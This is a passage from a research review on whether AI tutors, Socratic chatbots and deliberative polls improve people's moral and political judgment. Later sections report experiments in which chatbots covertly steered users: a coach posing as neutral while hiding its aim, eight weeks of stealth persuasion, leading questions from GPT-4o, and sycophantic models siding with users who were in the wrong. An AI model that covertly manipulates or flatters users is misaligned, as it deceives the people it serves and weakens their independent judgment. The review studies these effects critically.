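This is weak evidence, because nobody assigned people to get questions or not. The AI responded to what people told it, so those who were already good at spotting fakes may have prompted it to ask more questions. Guiding questions correlated even more strongly with accuracy *before* the AI's help (*r* = 0.46), which fits this explanation, although learning from earlier sessions could also contribute. Guiding questions appeared in 40 of the 48 cases in the analysis, so the correlations depend heavily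 on the other eight. The researchers also tested up to 21 features of the conversations against three measures of accuracy, and some correlations of this size would turn up by chance. Not every kind of question looked helpful, since people tended to do worse after the AI asked how confident they were (*r* = −0.42).

### How far tutoring resembles moral advice

Tutoring questions have right answers, and learners get feedback and usually want the skill, or at least the grade. Moral advice can lack any of these features, and each missing feature affects different conclusions from the tutoring evidence.

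**When there is no right answer**, a tutor lacks much of the information that made hints work. The hint-giving tutor in Turkey had the solution and a list of likely mistakes, and LearnLM had an explanation of the misconception behind each wrong answer. On a contested moral question, a chatbot that tells the pharmacist where she went wrong is giving her a verdict. So the finding that addressing an error works better than repeating a question applies only to the parts of a moral question that do have answers, such as what the hospital's rules require.

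The warning against judging an AI by how well people perform while using it still applies. A pharmacist who copies a verdict gets no practice in weighing reasons, whether or not the verdict is correct, though researchers would find the effect harder to measure. The advantage of judging your own work first also holds up fairly well, because Ates found it on a task without a single right answer. But graders in that trial rewarded well-built arguments, and people can build a good argument for a bad decision.

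*Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI tutor that might help with moral judgment, since spotting a bad argument is useful whatever one's moral views. The tutor asks for missing evidence, questions hidden assumptions, and argues back when a student's reasoning is faulty. Twenty people who tried it rated it above ordinary language models, but the researchers didn't test whether these people could spot fallacies on their own afterwards.

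**When there is no feedback**, the case for questions is even weaker. The tutors that raised unassisted scores all helped students find and correct their mistakes. The pharmacist may never learn whether her report prevented an overdose or her silence allowed one, and practice without feedback might even make her better at finding excuses for her friends. No trial here tested questions without feedback, so tutoring research gives little support to the idea that questions alone build moral skill.

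Students who practiced from books scored higher on the exam than those who practiced with plain GPT-4, so practice can help even without a tutor. But a teacher had just shown them how to solve similar problems. Students in the moral education programs described earlier also got feedback, from classmates who raised objections. An AI may be able to give feedback too. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practiced communicating with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the qualities measured, a very large effect. Although empathy has no answer key, people broadly agree on what it looks like, more than they agree on how much loyalty a friend deserves.

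The warning about copying is probably stronger when the user doesn't want the skill. The Turkish students' grades depended on the exam, and most of them still used plain GPT-4 mainly to get answers. The pharmacist faces no exam and wants to know what to do before her shift ends. But withholding answers helps only if people stay for the questions. The UK students had a teacher in the room and a human tutor to help when they got frustrated, while a chatbot user can open another chatbot.

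However, wanting the skill is different from caring about the answer. Few teenagers care which line is parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0, but the pharmacist may lie awake worrying about her friend, and that could make her think harder about a good question than any student would. If she hears about a near miss every month, she also loses more by skipping the practice than someone deciding whether to donate a kidney, who will probably never face that decision again.

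## What changes minds in deliberative polls: information, private thought or discussion

Most questions of public policy, like the pharmacist's question, have no answer key. Political scientists developed the deliberative poll to find out what people would think about such questions after considering them properly. Participants answer the same questions before and after they study and discuss an issue. The organizers give them facts, arguments and objections but never tell them what to conclude. This makes a deliberative poll one of the most thorough forms of prompted reflection that researchers have tested.

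A chatbot can easily give people information and prompt them to think by themselves, but it can only imitate a discussion among people with different lives and interests. AI could therefore do much of what a deliberative poll does if participants change their minds mostly because of information or private thought, but it might not be able to if discussion is the main cause.

### How a deliberative poll works

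Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Organizers interview a random sample of people about an issue and invite them to a weekend event.
2. Those who accept receive briefing materials that set out the main arguments for and against each proposal.
3. At the event, the organizers assign them at random to small groups. A trained moderator keeps each discussion civil and makes sure the group considers all the arguments in the briefing.
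4. Between discussions, participants question panels of experts or policymakers who disagree with one another.
5. At the end, participants answer the original questions again.

Groups in a deliberative poll never vote or try to agree, whereas a jury has to reach a verdict, which gives a lone dissenter a reason to give in. Participants answer a confidential questionnaire, so they can stay silent or nod along in the discussion and still record what they think. Confidentiality matters because people in the Russian conformity experiment often told a group one thing and wrote down another.

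The procedure doesn't remove every source of influence, because someone has to choose the arguments for the briefing. Experts on the panels also give opposing verdicts, much like the rival AI mentors that Volkman and Gabriels propose.

### Two days of talk about natural gas

Tanzania discovered natural gas off its southern coast in 2010. Policymakers privately doubted that subsistence farmers could deliberate about anything so technical. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*. In early 2015, interviewers asked 2,001 adults from across the country what Tanzania should do with the gas. A random 702 of them watched a half-hour video on the pros and cons of the main options. Researchers, industry representatives, civil society leaders and politicians from all three major parties had approved the script. The team invited a random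 401 of the viewers to deliberate for two days in Dar es Salaam, and 370 went. Some weeks later, interviewers phoned everyone from the original survey and reached 93% of them.

The table compares people who only saw the video, and people who were also invited to deliberate, with people who got neither. The differences are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Video only | Video and deliberation |
|---|---|---|
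| Support for extracting and exporting the gas | −0.02 | +0.27 |
| Support for saving the revenue | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Support for cash payments to households | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Support for spending on social services | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Support for transparency and oversight | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| Knowledge about the gas | +0.13 | +0.33 |

The video taught people something but hardly changed their opinions. Deliberation changed opinions on three of the five policy topics, with a borderline result on transparency. On one question in the Center for Global Development's *Tanzania Poll Results*, 62% of people who neither saw the video nor deliberated preferred selling the gas for revenue to using it for cheap electricity, compared with 65% of those who only saw the video and 76% of those who also deliberated.

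Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation, not information, changed people's minds. They describe the knowledge gains of people who deliberated and people who only saw the video as statistically indistinguishable, but their own estimates are 0.33 and 0.13, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The people who deliberated spent part of the two days questioning gas researchers, politicians and civil servants, so they probably heard facts and arguments that weren't in the video. The experiment shows that two days of deliberation can change minds in ways a half-hour video can't, but not how much of the change came from talking to other citizens, hearing the experts' answers or having two days to think.

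The wording of the questions also affected the answers. When interviewers asked only whether the gas should make fuel and electricity cheaper, a strong majority said yes. When they asked people to choose between cheap electricity and money for roads, schools and clinics, a majority chose the money. One sentence about this trade-off apparently changed more people's answers than the video did. An AI could easily ask a question that states what people would give up with each option, without recommending either.

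### Whether leaders or majorities swayed the groups

If participants had just followed whoever led the discussion, deliberation would be a form of deference. In an earlier study in São Tomé and Príncipe, Humphreys and colleagues found that group leaders largely drove the results of public discussions about oil money. The organizers of the Tanzanian poll therefore told facilitators to encourage people to speak but never to give their own opinions. They also assigned facilitators to groups at random and recorded the facilitators' views beforehand.

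The precaution seems to have worked. When a facilitator's starting view was one point higher on the researchers' scale, participants' final answers were only 0.02 points higher (95% interval about −0.03 to +0.07). This is encouraging for AI that asks questions, since it suggests that people can run a discussion without passing on their opinions. But the facilitators said very little about the issue, whereas a Socratic assistant that picks out contradictions and chooses each question to fit the last answer has many more opportunities to influence people.

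The evidence on majority influence is weaker. Random assignment gave some groups more supporters of a policy than others, so the researchers could check whether people moved toward their groupmates' initial views. They found no sign that people did, or that men, richer people or the better educated had more influence than others. But the estimates are imprecise. On cash payments, people whose groupmates started out one point more supportive could have ended up anywhere from 0.3 points less supportive to 0.6 points more.

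A much larger set of data narrows this down. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, combined 21 deliberative polls with 372 small groups, which gave them 2,601 cases of one group discussing one issue. They looked for three ways in which a group can distort its members' views:

- **Homogenization** means that members' views become more alike. The researchers measured it as *s*₁ − *s*₂, the fall in the standard deviation of a group's answers on a scale from 0 to 1.
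- **Polarization** means that the group's average moves toward whichever end of the scale it started nearer to.
- **Domination** means that the average moves toward the starting views of members who are male, better educated or richer.

Opinions within groups became more alike in 59.5% of cases, but their standard deviation fell by only 0.013 on average. In a varied group of 20, it would fall slightly more than that if the two people at opposite ends each moved a tenth of the scale toward the middle. Groups moved away from the middle of the scale (polarized) in 45% of cases, slightly less often than they moved toward it. They moved toward the views of advantaged members in 45% to 49% of cases, depending on the kind of advantage. Individuals did change their answers, by a fifth of the scale on average, though some of that was presumably the ordinary instability found when people answer the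 same question twice.

Luskin and colleagues credit the design, especially the random mix of people in each group and the absence of any group decision or show of hands. They note that other kinds of deliberation sometimes produce strong conformity. But all 21 events used much the same design, so comparing them can't show which of its features prevents distortion. James Fishkin of Stanford, who holds the trademark on Deliberative Polling, coauthored this study, the Tanzanian one and several others on the method, so evidence from other researchers is especially useful.

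### Changes that come before the discussion

One such study, Goodin and Niemeyer's *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, suggests that discussion matters less than its advocates think. The study followed a citizens' jury, a small panel of members of the public, considering an environmental issue in Australia. The jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer attribute this largely to "deliberation within", people weighing the issue in their own heads. If they are right, an AI that got people to think hard about good information might achieve most of what a deliberative poll does.

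The jury had no comparison group, and the information came first, so it had the first chance to change the opinions that were easiest to change. The result also needn't conflict with the Tanzanian one. Jurors presumably knew that they would soon have to discuss what they were hearing, so they had more reason to think about it than people who watched the Tanzanian video without an invitation to Dar es Salaam.

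Farrar and colleagues separated the two phases by varying the order of discussion. In March 2002, 132 people from New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns spent a weekend considering whether to expand or end passenger flights at the regional airport and whether towns should share the tax revenue from new businesses. Half of the small groups discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed revenue sharing first. Everyone answered the same questions before the event, after the first session and at the end. Both halves had received the same briefing materials on both issues, so any difference between them after the first session should have come from that session.

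On revenue sharing, the discussion session accounted for nearly all of the change in opinion. On a scale from −1 (town control of all revenue) to 1 (voluntary or state-encouraged sharing), people who had just discussed the issue had moved 0.31 toward sharing, while people who had discussed the airport instead hadn't moved. The airport groups discussed revenue sharing that afternoon, and by the end of the weekend they had moved 0.32 toward it.

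The airport results look more like the Australian jury's. By the end of the first session, people who had discussed the airport had moved 0.17 toward ending passenger service. Those who hadn't yet discussed it had moved about half as far, and the difference could be due to chance. Neither group moved noticeably after that. Most of the change seems to have come before the weekend, from the briefing materials and from conversations with family and colleagues. But the study was small, and discussion may still have had a sizable effect. The 95% interval for the airport session's added effect runs from about −0.11 to +0.27.

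Farrar and colleagues suggest that discussion changes minds more when people haven't thought much about an issue. In the year before the poll, the area's main newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. Their explanation can't be confirmed from only two issues, but it fits the earlier suggestion that newcomers to a subject need more help than experienced people.

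Participants in the New Haven sessions also learned facts. Those who discussed revenue sharing first went from 24% to 64% correct on two questions about it, while those who discussed the airport first went from 27% to 34%. Each session combined small-group discussion with a panel of experts, and Farrar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the two. So neither the Tanzanian nor the New Haven experiment shows whether participants learned more from one another or from the experts.

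### Thinking alone and thinking together

The most direct comparison of private thought with discussion took place online in 2017. Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, recruited constituents of two US senators, Mike Crapo and Thom Tillis, to consider immigration reform. The senators didn't join in, but participants knew that their offices would receive a report on the results. The researchers assigned people at random to one of three groups and analyzed the answers of 402:

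- **Discussion:** 198 people met in 39 moderated text chats of two to nine participants. They watched short videos on three approaches to immigration and discussed the pros and cons of each.
- **Private thought:** 102 people watched the same videos and considered the same trade-offs in a questionnaire designed to stop them from rushing through.
- **Information only:** 102 people had access to the same material but could skip it.

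The table shows how much higher the first two groups scored than the information-only group, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Private thought | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Positive attitude toward the session | 4 | 10 |
| Feeling that they had learned or changed their minds | 5 | 9 |
| Enthusiasm about the issue | 3 | 9 |
| Correct answers on a factual quiz | 7 | 4 |
| Average across all nine outcomes | 3.3 | 5.8 |

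Discussion had the larger overall benefit, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But most of its advantage was in how people felt about the experience. The researchers measured whether people believed they had changed their minds or learned something, but not whether their views on immigration policy had changed. As in the experiments on tutoring and moral advice, such reports are weak evidence of better judgment. People who had thought alone did slightly better on the factual quiz, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

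The chats also lasted 45 minutes to an hour, while the private questionnaire took 10 to 20 minutes. A fairer test would give people who think alone the full hour. People who joined a chat also had to turn up at a set time, so they may have been more motivated than those who didn't. The researchers used statistical weights to correct for the differences they measured, but these didn't include motivation.

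Even so, the result is encouraging for prompted reflection without a group. People who had to consider each trade-off gained more than people who only had the material available. A chatbot could take people through the same steps and also reply to what they wrote, which the questionnaire couldn't do. That may matter, because one argument for discussion is that people reason better when someone challenges them and they have to either answer or change their position.

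### Opinions fade, but some habits last

A change of mind during a weekend of deliberation may not last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed 523 registered voters who had spent a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019 discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Before the event, Republicans and Democrats were sharply divided on 26 of the 47 proposals. By the end, their average positions had moved closer on 20 of those. A comparison group of 844 voters who didn't attend hardly changed.

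Ten months later, most of this had faded. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), participants' average score on immigration had fallen from 4.3 to 3.2 over the weekend, but then rose back to 4.0. Compared with the changes in the other group, the effect on policy views seems to have disappeared. Fishkin and colleagues think people forgot what they had heard and went back to their usual friends and news. They argue that this doesn't matter for a public consultation, which aims to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. The fading matters more for a tool meant to improve someone's judgment. Still, returning to an old view doesn't prove that a person had merely deferred, because an election campaign also gives people new arguments.

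Some effects did last. Ten months later, participants were following the campaign more closely than the comparison group and were more confident that their opinions were worth hearing. Their general political knowledge, such as which party controlled the Senate, hadn't improved by the end of the weekend, but now it was better than the comparison group's, so they had apparently kept learning on their own. Shortly before the 2020 election, about 60% of them intended to vote for Joe Biden, compared with 45% of the comparison group. Participants had been slightly more liberal and better educated to begin with, but a statistical model that allowed for their starting views still underestimated their support for Biden.

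So an intervention could improve how people approach later questions even if they forget what they concluded about the first one. It is unclear whether a conversation with a chatbot could do this. The voters in Dallas had traveled across the country, stayed with the same small group for days and got to know people they disagreed with. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, examines whether an automated process could create more deliberative voters on a larger scale.

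### An AI that asks people for their arguments

Deliberative polls are expensive, and even well-funded ones reach only a few hundred people. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that AI could take over three of the costly jobs: prompting people to reflect, summarizing thousands of contributions, and keeping discussions civil. They want AI to make information easier to get, while people still do the slow work of thinking it over and make all the judgments themselves.

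The Stanford working paper *Beyond argumentation* reports two preregistered experiments with 5,000 Americans that tested the first of these jobs. An AI conducted a Socratic dialogue, asking people for the arguments behind their position on a contested policy. The first experiment, on gun restrictions based on mental health, compared this dialogue with writing a reflective paragraph alone, an AI that helped people manage their emotions, and an AI that only corrected their grammar. People with extreme positions became significantly more moderate after the Socratic dialogue than after the alternatives.

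The second experiment covered abortion, handguns and voter identification, and compared the dialogue with grammar correction. People with extreme positions again became more moderate. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The comparison groups included people with extreme positions too, so the usual drift of extreme answers toward the average can't explain the result.

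The comparison with reflective writing matters most here, because both groups had to think about their reasons but only one had an AI responding with questions. The dialogue had more effect, which suggests that being questioned, even by a machine, adds something to private thought. This fits the earlier evidence that general instructions to reflect do little.

The questioner's contribution is less clear. The public registration of the gun experiment, *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025), describes the aim as improving the quality of people's arguments. But in the transcripts, the moderation was associated with greater consideration of other perspectives, not with better arguments. Lara and Deckers expect a Socratic assistant to help mainly by exposing contradictions and bad inferences. This evidence suggests it may help more by reminding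 people that others see the issue differently.

People felt equally in control whichever kind of help they got. The paper presents this as a sign that the dialogue preserved their autonomy, but it is weak evidence. The effects were concentrated among people who had little confidence in their position, took their cues from political leaders and rarely talked to supporters of the other party. They may have borrowed their positions from a party, and the AI's questions may have made them examine those positions for the first time, which would make them more independent. Or their readiness to take cues from politicians may extend to an AI, and its questions may have hinted that a moderate answer was expected. The test suggested earlier, changing the case so that a person's stated reason no longer applies, could help distinguish these explanations.

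Only some of the effects lasted a month. There was also little sign that people had become more moderate on issues they hadn't discussed with the AI. If the dialogue had taught them a general habit of looking for other perspectives, it should have affected those issues too. So far, the Socratic AI seems to change people's opinions on the issues they discuss with it rather than train their judgment more generally.

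AI could also weaken group discussion. If all the members prepare with the same chatbot, they may all miss what it leaves out and wrongly think they reached their agreement independently. The same can happen with AI mentors built on one model. Enríquez and colleagues list this mistake, known as correlation neglect, among the obstacles to good deliberation online.

Some AI tools bring back the group verdict that deliberative polls avoid. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* discusses the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that collects people's individual views and drafts a statement of common ground for them to approve. According to a critique in Communications of the ACM, people who each deal separately with a machine aren't deliberating, and maximizing agreement leaves out the exploration of conflicting ideas. The drafts may be useful when a group has to act together. But someone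 who approves a well-worded compromise may be deferring to the AI that wrote it, so approval alone doesn't show that anyone's judgment has improved.

### Is moderation an improvement?

Becoming more moderate is easy to mistake for becoming wiser. Luskin and colleagues offer a way to keep the two apart. They define a person's full-consideration attitude, *A\**, as the one she would hold with unlimited information and unlimited time to reflect. How appropriate her actual attitude *A* is depends on how close it comes to that:

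α = 1 − |*A* − *A\**|

Suppose two pharmacists rate how often hospitals should punish staff who fail to report near misses, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). Each would settle on 0.9 after full consideration. The first starts at 0.6 and moves to 0.8 after a Socratic conversation, so her view becomes more extreme and her α rises from 0.7 to 0.9. The second starts at 0.9 and moves to 0.7 after hearing that many people disagree. His view becomes more moderate, but his α falls from 1 to 0.8.

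Real deliberation doesn't always lead to the middle either. In Tanzania, it enlarged an existing majority for selling the gas. In Dallas, the two parties moved closer on most of the divisive proposals, but the average view on immigration moved further from the midpoint. Anyone who judged success by moderation would have counted the larger majority and the immigration shift as failures.

Agreement with experts isn't a safe measure of good judgment either. Tanzanians who deliberated moved toward economists' usual advice on selling gas but ignored the advice to save the proceeds. On selling the gas, they also moved further from Tanzanian officials, academics and other elites, who were less keen on it than ordinary citizens. By this measure, the same two days of deliberation made people's judgment better or worse depending on the issue and the choice of expert.

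The Socratic AI led people to consider a wider range of perspectives, so it improved judgment by one of the substitutes for accuracy described earlier. It's unclear whether it also improved how people respond to good arguments, another of those substitutes, because nobody varied how good the arguments were. Considering the other side is valuable when a person has overlooked something, but when the other side is wrong, it may only make people less sure of what they rightly believed.

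Farrar and colleagues tested whether people had come to share an understanding of what they disagreed about. This measure favors neither middle positions nor expert opinions. Without a shared understanding, majority preferences can form a cycle, so that whichever option wins, most voters would have preferred another. If a third of voters rank three options *x*, *y*, *z*, another third rank them *y*, *z*, *x*, and the rest rank them *z*, *x*, *y*, then two-thirds prefer *x* to *y*, two-thirds prefer *y* to *z*, and two-thirds prefer *z* to *x*.

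This can't happen if everyone's rankings fit along a single line, so that each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favorite. For revenue sharing, the line ran from town control through voluntary and state-encouraged sharing to compulsory sharing. Someone who liked town control best and compulsory sharing second didn't fit. *S* is the largest share of people whose rankings all fit the same line. Among people who discussed revenue sharing first, *S* rose from 0.47 to 0.78 after that session. Among those who discussed the airport first, it rose only from 0.56 to 0.63, then to 0.84 after they discussed revenue sharing.

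So people who disagree about the answer can come to agree on what the question is, which seems to improve a group's judgment. But they might have picked up the line from the experts or the briefing without working it out for themselves. The measure also applies only to groups, so it can't show whether an AI helped one pharmacist.

Tests for individuals would have to include cases where an extreme position is correct. Researchers could ask, for example, whether a proposed tax would pay for a program when published figures clearly show that it wouldn't. People who were already certain that it wouldn't should still be certain after a Socratic dialogue. If they become less sure, the AI is creating doubt without improving their judgment.

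Contested questions need a different benchmark. Researchers could give a random part of the sample several weeks of study, expert testimony and discussion, and treat their final views as a rough estimate of what full consideration would produce. They could then check whether a short session with the AI moves similar people in the same direction, especially on issues where the weeks of deliberation moved people away from the middle. The benchmark would be flawed, because a group can still reach a mistaken view after weeks of discussion. But an AI that made people more moderate on every issue, even those where longer deliberation had the opposite effect, would clearly be doing something other than helping them think.

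## Can an AI's questions steer people as much as its verdicts?

The Socratic AI made Americans more moderate about guns and abortion, and it left them feeling as much in control as an AI that only corrected their grammar did. But people can feel in control even when someone else's choice of questions leads them to a conclusion. If questions steer people as strongly as verdicts do, an AI that only asks questions protects their independence no better than one that tells them what to do.

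### How a question can carry a conclusion

A question can steer people through what it presupposes. "What does the hospital lose when staff hide mistakes?" assumes that keeping quiet means hiding something and that the hospital loses by it. The pharmacist can object to these assumptions only if she notices them.

Even fair questions can steer people through the considerations they raise, as when the Socratic assistant asked about the next patient but not about her colleague's bad month. Order can matter too, as it did for the philosophers who rated diverting the boxcar more harshly when they read that case second.

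A chatbot can also steer someone by choosing when to stop asking questions. Suppose the pharmacist is so torn that after each question she is equally likely to lean toward or against a report, whatever she thought before. If the chatbot always asks four questions, she ends up leaning toward a report half the time. If it stops as soon as she leans that way, and never asks more than four, she ends up leaning toward a report 94% of the time, although no single question is biased.

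A roughly neutral series of questions about her case might be:

1. What matters to you in this decision?
2. What could happen to patients if you report the error, and if you don't?
3. What could happen to your colleague if you report it, and if you don't?
4. What would you need to find out before deciding?
5. What is the best argument against the option you now prefer?

A series loaded toward reporting might be:

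1. How would you feel if the next patient took the overdose?
2. What does the hospital lose when staff hide mistakes?
3. Would a true friend ask you to put patients at risk for him?
4. What is still stopping you from reporting it?

The loaded series never mentions a downside of reporting, and its last question implies that silence is the choice that needs explaining. The Socratic assistant in the earlier example asked almost the same question. The neutral series isn't perfectly neutral, since it asks about patients before the colleague, but a designer could randomize the order across users.

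Chatbots already ask questions with built-in premises. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Some then discussed it aloud with GPT-4o, while a control group only recorded their own views. When GPT-4o was told to hold that feminism had gone too far, it used leading questions in more conversations and offered evidence in fewer than when it was told to hold the opposite view. The study didn't test whether those questions changed anyone's mind.

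GPT-4o also moved opinions when it wasn't told to take a side. Compared with the control group, people who talked to that version shifted about 0.4 points toward "not far enough" on an 11-point scale. The shift was about 1 point when GPT-4o was told to hold that position. A company therefore can't make a chatbot neutral just by not giving it a hidden aim.

### A neutral coach with a hidden aim

The most direct evidence on steering through questions comes from *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 53 people in Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who does poor work and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler. After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes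 and then rated the act again. The chatbot discussed the act in four rounds, and a control chatbot discussed something harmless, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets, in the other four.

The first chatbot's instructions described it as an ethics coach "with neutral position", but also specified which way it should steer the user. If someone had rated an act above 5, it raised mitigating factors, such as pressure on the person or reversible consequences. For ratings below 5, it raised foreseeable harm and the duties that come with a role. At exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. It had to present these points through questions and comparisons, without judging the user or revealing its aim.

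The average ratings changed as follows:

| What the chatbot did | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urged strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Urged leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Discussed another topic | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

These figures cover the 26 people whom the coach pushed in both directions and who answered the follow-up. Among all 47 who answered it, the coach's case for leniency lowered ratings slightly more, from 7.48 to 6.98 and then 6.81.

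Participants found the coach no more convincing than the control chatbot, and liked the two about equally. Teng and colleagues conclude that people didn't notice the influence. That would fit the verdict experiments, in which people underestimated how much advice had affected them. But the control chatbot talked about cats, and people can find a chatbot convincing on that subject too, so similar scores don't show that they missed the coach's attempt to change their minds.

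Besides asking questions, the coach was instructed to offer comparisons and one or two common-sense principles. No group got a verdict, so the study can show that a conversation built around questions changes people's moral ratings, but not whether a verdict would have changed them more.

### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

The sample was small, but the choice of targets is a more serious problem. The coach always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift on their own (regression to the mean), as in the Reflecti-Mate study.

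The study's overall measure of persuasion doesn't remove this drift. For the coach, it counted every move toward the target as a success. For the control chatbot, it counted rises as positive and falls as negative, so drift from the two ends largely canceled out. The coach could therefore have scored higher without persuading anyone.

Teng and colleagues therefore ran a separate check, splitting the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below. Right after the conversation, ratings had moved significantly more with the coach than in the matching control group, both for strictness (p = 0.008) and, narrowly, for leniency (p = 0.045). The strict and lenient ratings had started about equally far from these participants' average control rating, so drift should have moved both by similar amounts, but the strict shift was three times as large. The coach probably had an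 immediate effect, at least when it urged strictness.

The loaded questions may not account for all of that effect. An even-handed conversation about the same act might have produced some of the same movement, because discussing the act gives people a reason to judge it again, and their new rating may be closer to the middle of the scale. People who have just spent five minutes on cats and dogs can remember their first rating and repeat it.

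The check doesn't establish that the coach's influence lasted two weeks. It compared ratings right after the conversation with ratings at the follow-up. Control ratings that had begun above 5 fell significantly, while those that the coach had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers treat this as evidence of lasting persuasion, but it means the control ratings were moving closer to the coached ones. If one group drops half a point at once and stays there, and the other drops almost as far over the next two weeks, the conversation has made little lasting difference. The useful comparison is between each group's first and last ratings, which the paper doesn't report for the split controls.

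The coach also had no consistent effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved. Teng and colleagues point out that its instructions targeted only ratings of immorality, and that punishment is a separate judgment. Still, someone who had really come to see an act as much worse might be expected to want more punishment for it.

Randomly choosing which way the coach pushed each person would solve most of these problems. Half of the people who rated an act at 3 would talk to a coach that urged strictness, and the other half to one that urged leniency. Drift would affect both halves equally, so any difference between them would come from the coach.

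### Chatbots with a moral outlook

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, did assign the direction at random. They built two versions of GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontological principles, which judge acts by moral rules, and the other from utilitarian ones. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 again on their own.

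In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce the better outcome overall, while in the other half, a similar act would not be worth the harm. If a person rejects the harmful act in a share *R*₁ of the first kind and *R*₂ of the second, their utilitarian score is *U* = *R*₂ − *R*₁, and their deontological score is *D* = *R*₁ / (1 − *U*). Someone who rejects 50% of the first kind and 90% of the second has a *U* of 0.4 and a *D* of about 0.83. The two scores let researchers measure concern for outcomes separately from reluctance to cause harm.

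People moved toward their chatbot's outlook. On a standardized scale, average deontological scores in the group with the rule-based chatbot rose from −0.23 to 0.60 and were still 0.37 two weeks later. Average utilitarian scores in the other group rose from −0.24 to 0.60 and were still 0.44 two weeks later. About 72% of the shift in deontological scores and 81% of the shift in utilitarian scores therefore remained. The gaps between the two groups were large right after the conversations (d = 0.90 on deontological scores and 0.98 on utilitarian ones) and moderate two weeks later (0.53 and 0.73).

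A second experiment with 274 Americans added a group with no chatbot and found similar immediate effects (d = 0.77 for the rule-based chatbot and 0.67 for the utilitarian one). Participants then rated 11 proposed policies, such as mandatory vaccination. A statistical model estimated that the rule-based chatbot, by raising deontological scores, lowered people's intention to vote for each policy by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no such detectable effect. The policy result is weaker evidence than the shifts on the dilemmas because the model assumes that the change in moral scores caused the change in voting intentions.

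Regression to the mean can't explain why the two groups moved apart, so this is much better evidence of lasting influence than the Hong Kong study. But the follow-up reused the same 20 dilemmas, and some people may have remembered their answers. These chatbots also argued from their principles, so the study tested the effect of an AI that keeps giving reasons from one moral outlook, not one that only asks questions.

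The closest comparison between asking and telling comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults in which chatbots used different strategies to change people's views. Chatbots told to use deep canvassing, which relies on drawing out a person's own views and experiences, were less persuasive than those simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Chatbots told to supply facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction.

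*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found a similar pattern with conspiracy theories. A chatbot that used evidence and arguments lowered belief by 10.9 points out of 100, while one that had to persuade without them lowered it by only 3.8. Questions that merely invite people to talk therefore probably steer them less than reasoned advice does. Questions that bring in new facts may steer them more, but they are also the most likely to improve someone's judgment. A question about the near-identical labels helps the pharmacist because it changes how she sees the case, so a designer can't remove that influence without removing the help.

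Steering may also be weaker in everyday use than in experiments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, it covertly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single conversation openly devoted to the subject. The effect was small mainly because the subject seldom came up, and 40% of the covert group never saw it mentioned. This finding is less reassuring about moral advice, because the pharmacist raises the subject herself.

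### Questions that only confirm

A questioner can also fail by following the user too closely. If the pharmacist is inclined to stay silent, a chatbot might ask how long she has known her colleague to be careful, and what his trust means to her. She would feel that she had reflected, but every answer would support what she already wanted to do. AI researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them.

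In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, people who got endorsement rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75%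 of the rest.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and didn't include a neutral chatbot, so they can't show how far either response moved people from where they would have been without AI. The researchers report that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, which is a risk for any AI designed to ask questions. If the pharmacist says she will keep quiet and the chatbot asks how she will tell her colleague, she may reasonably infer that it agrees with her.

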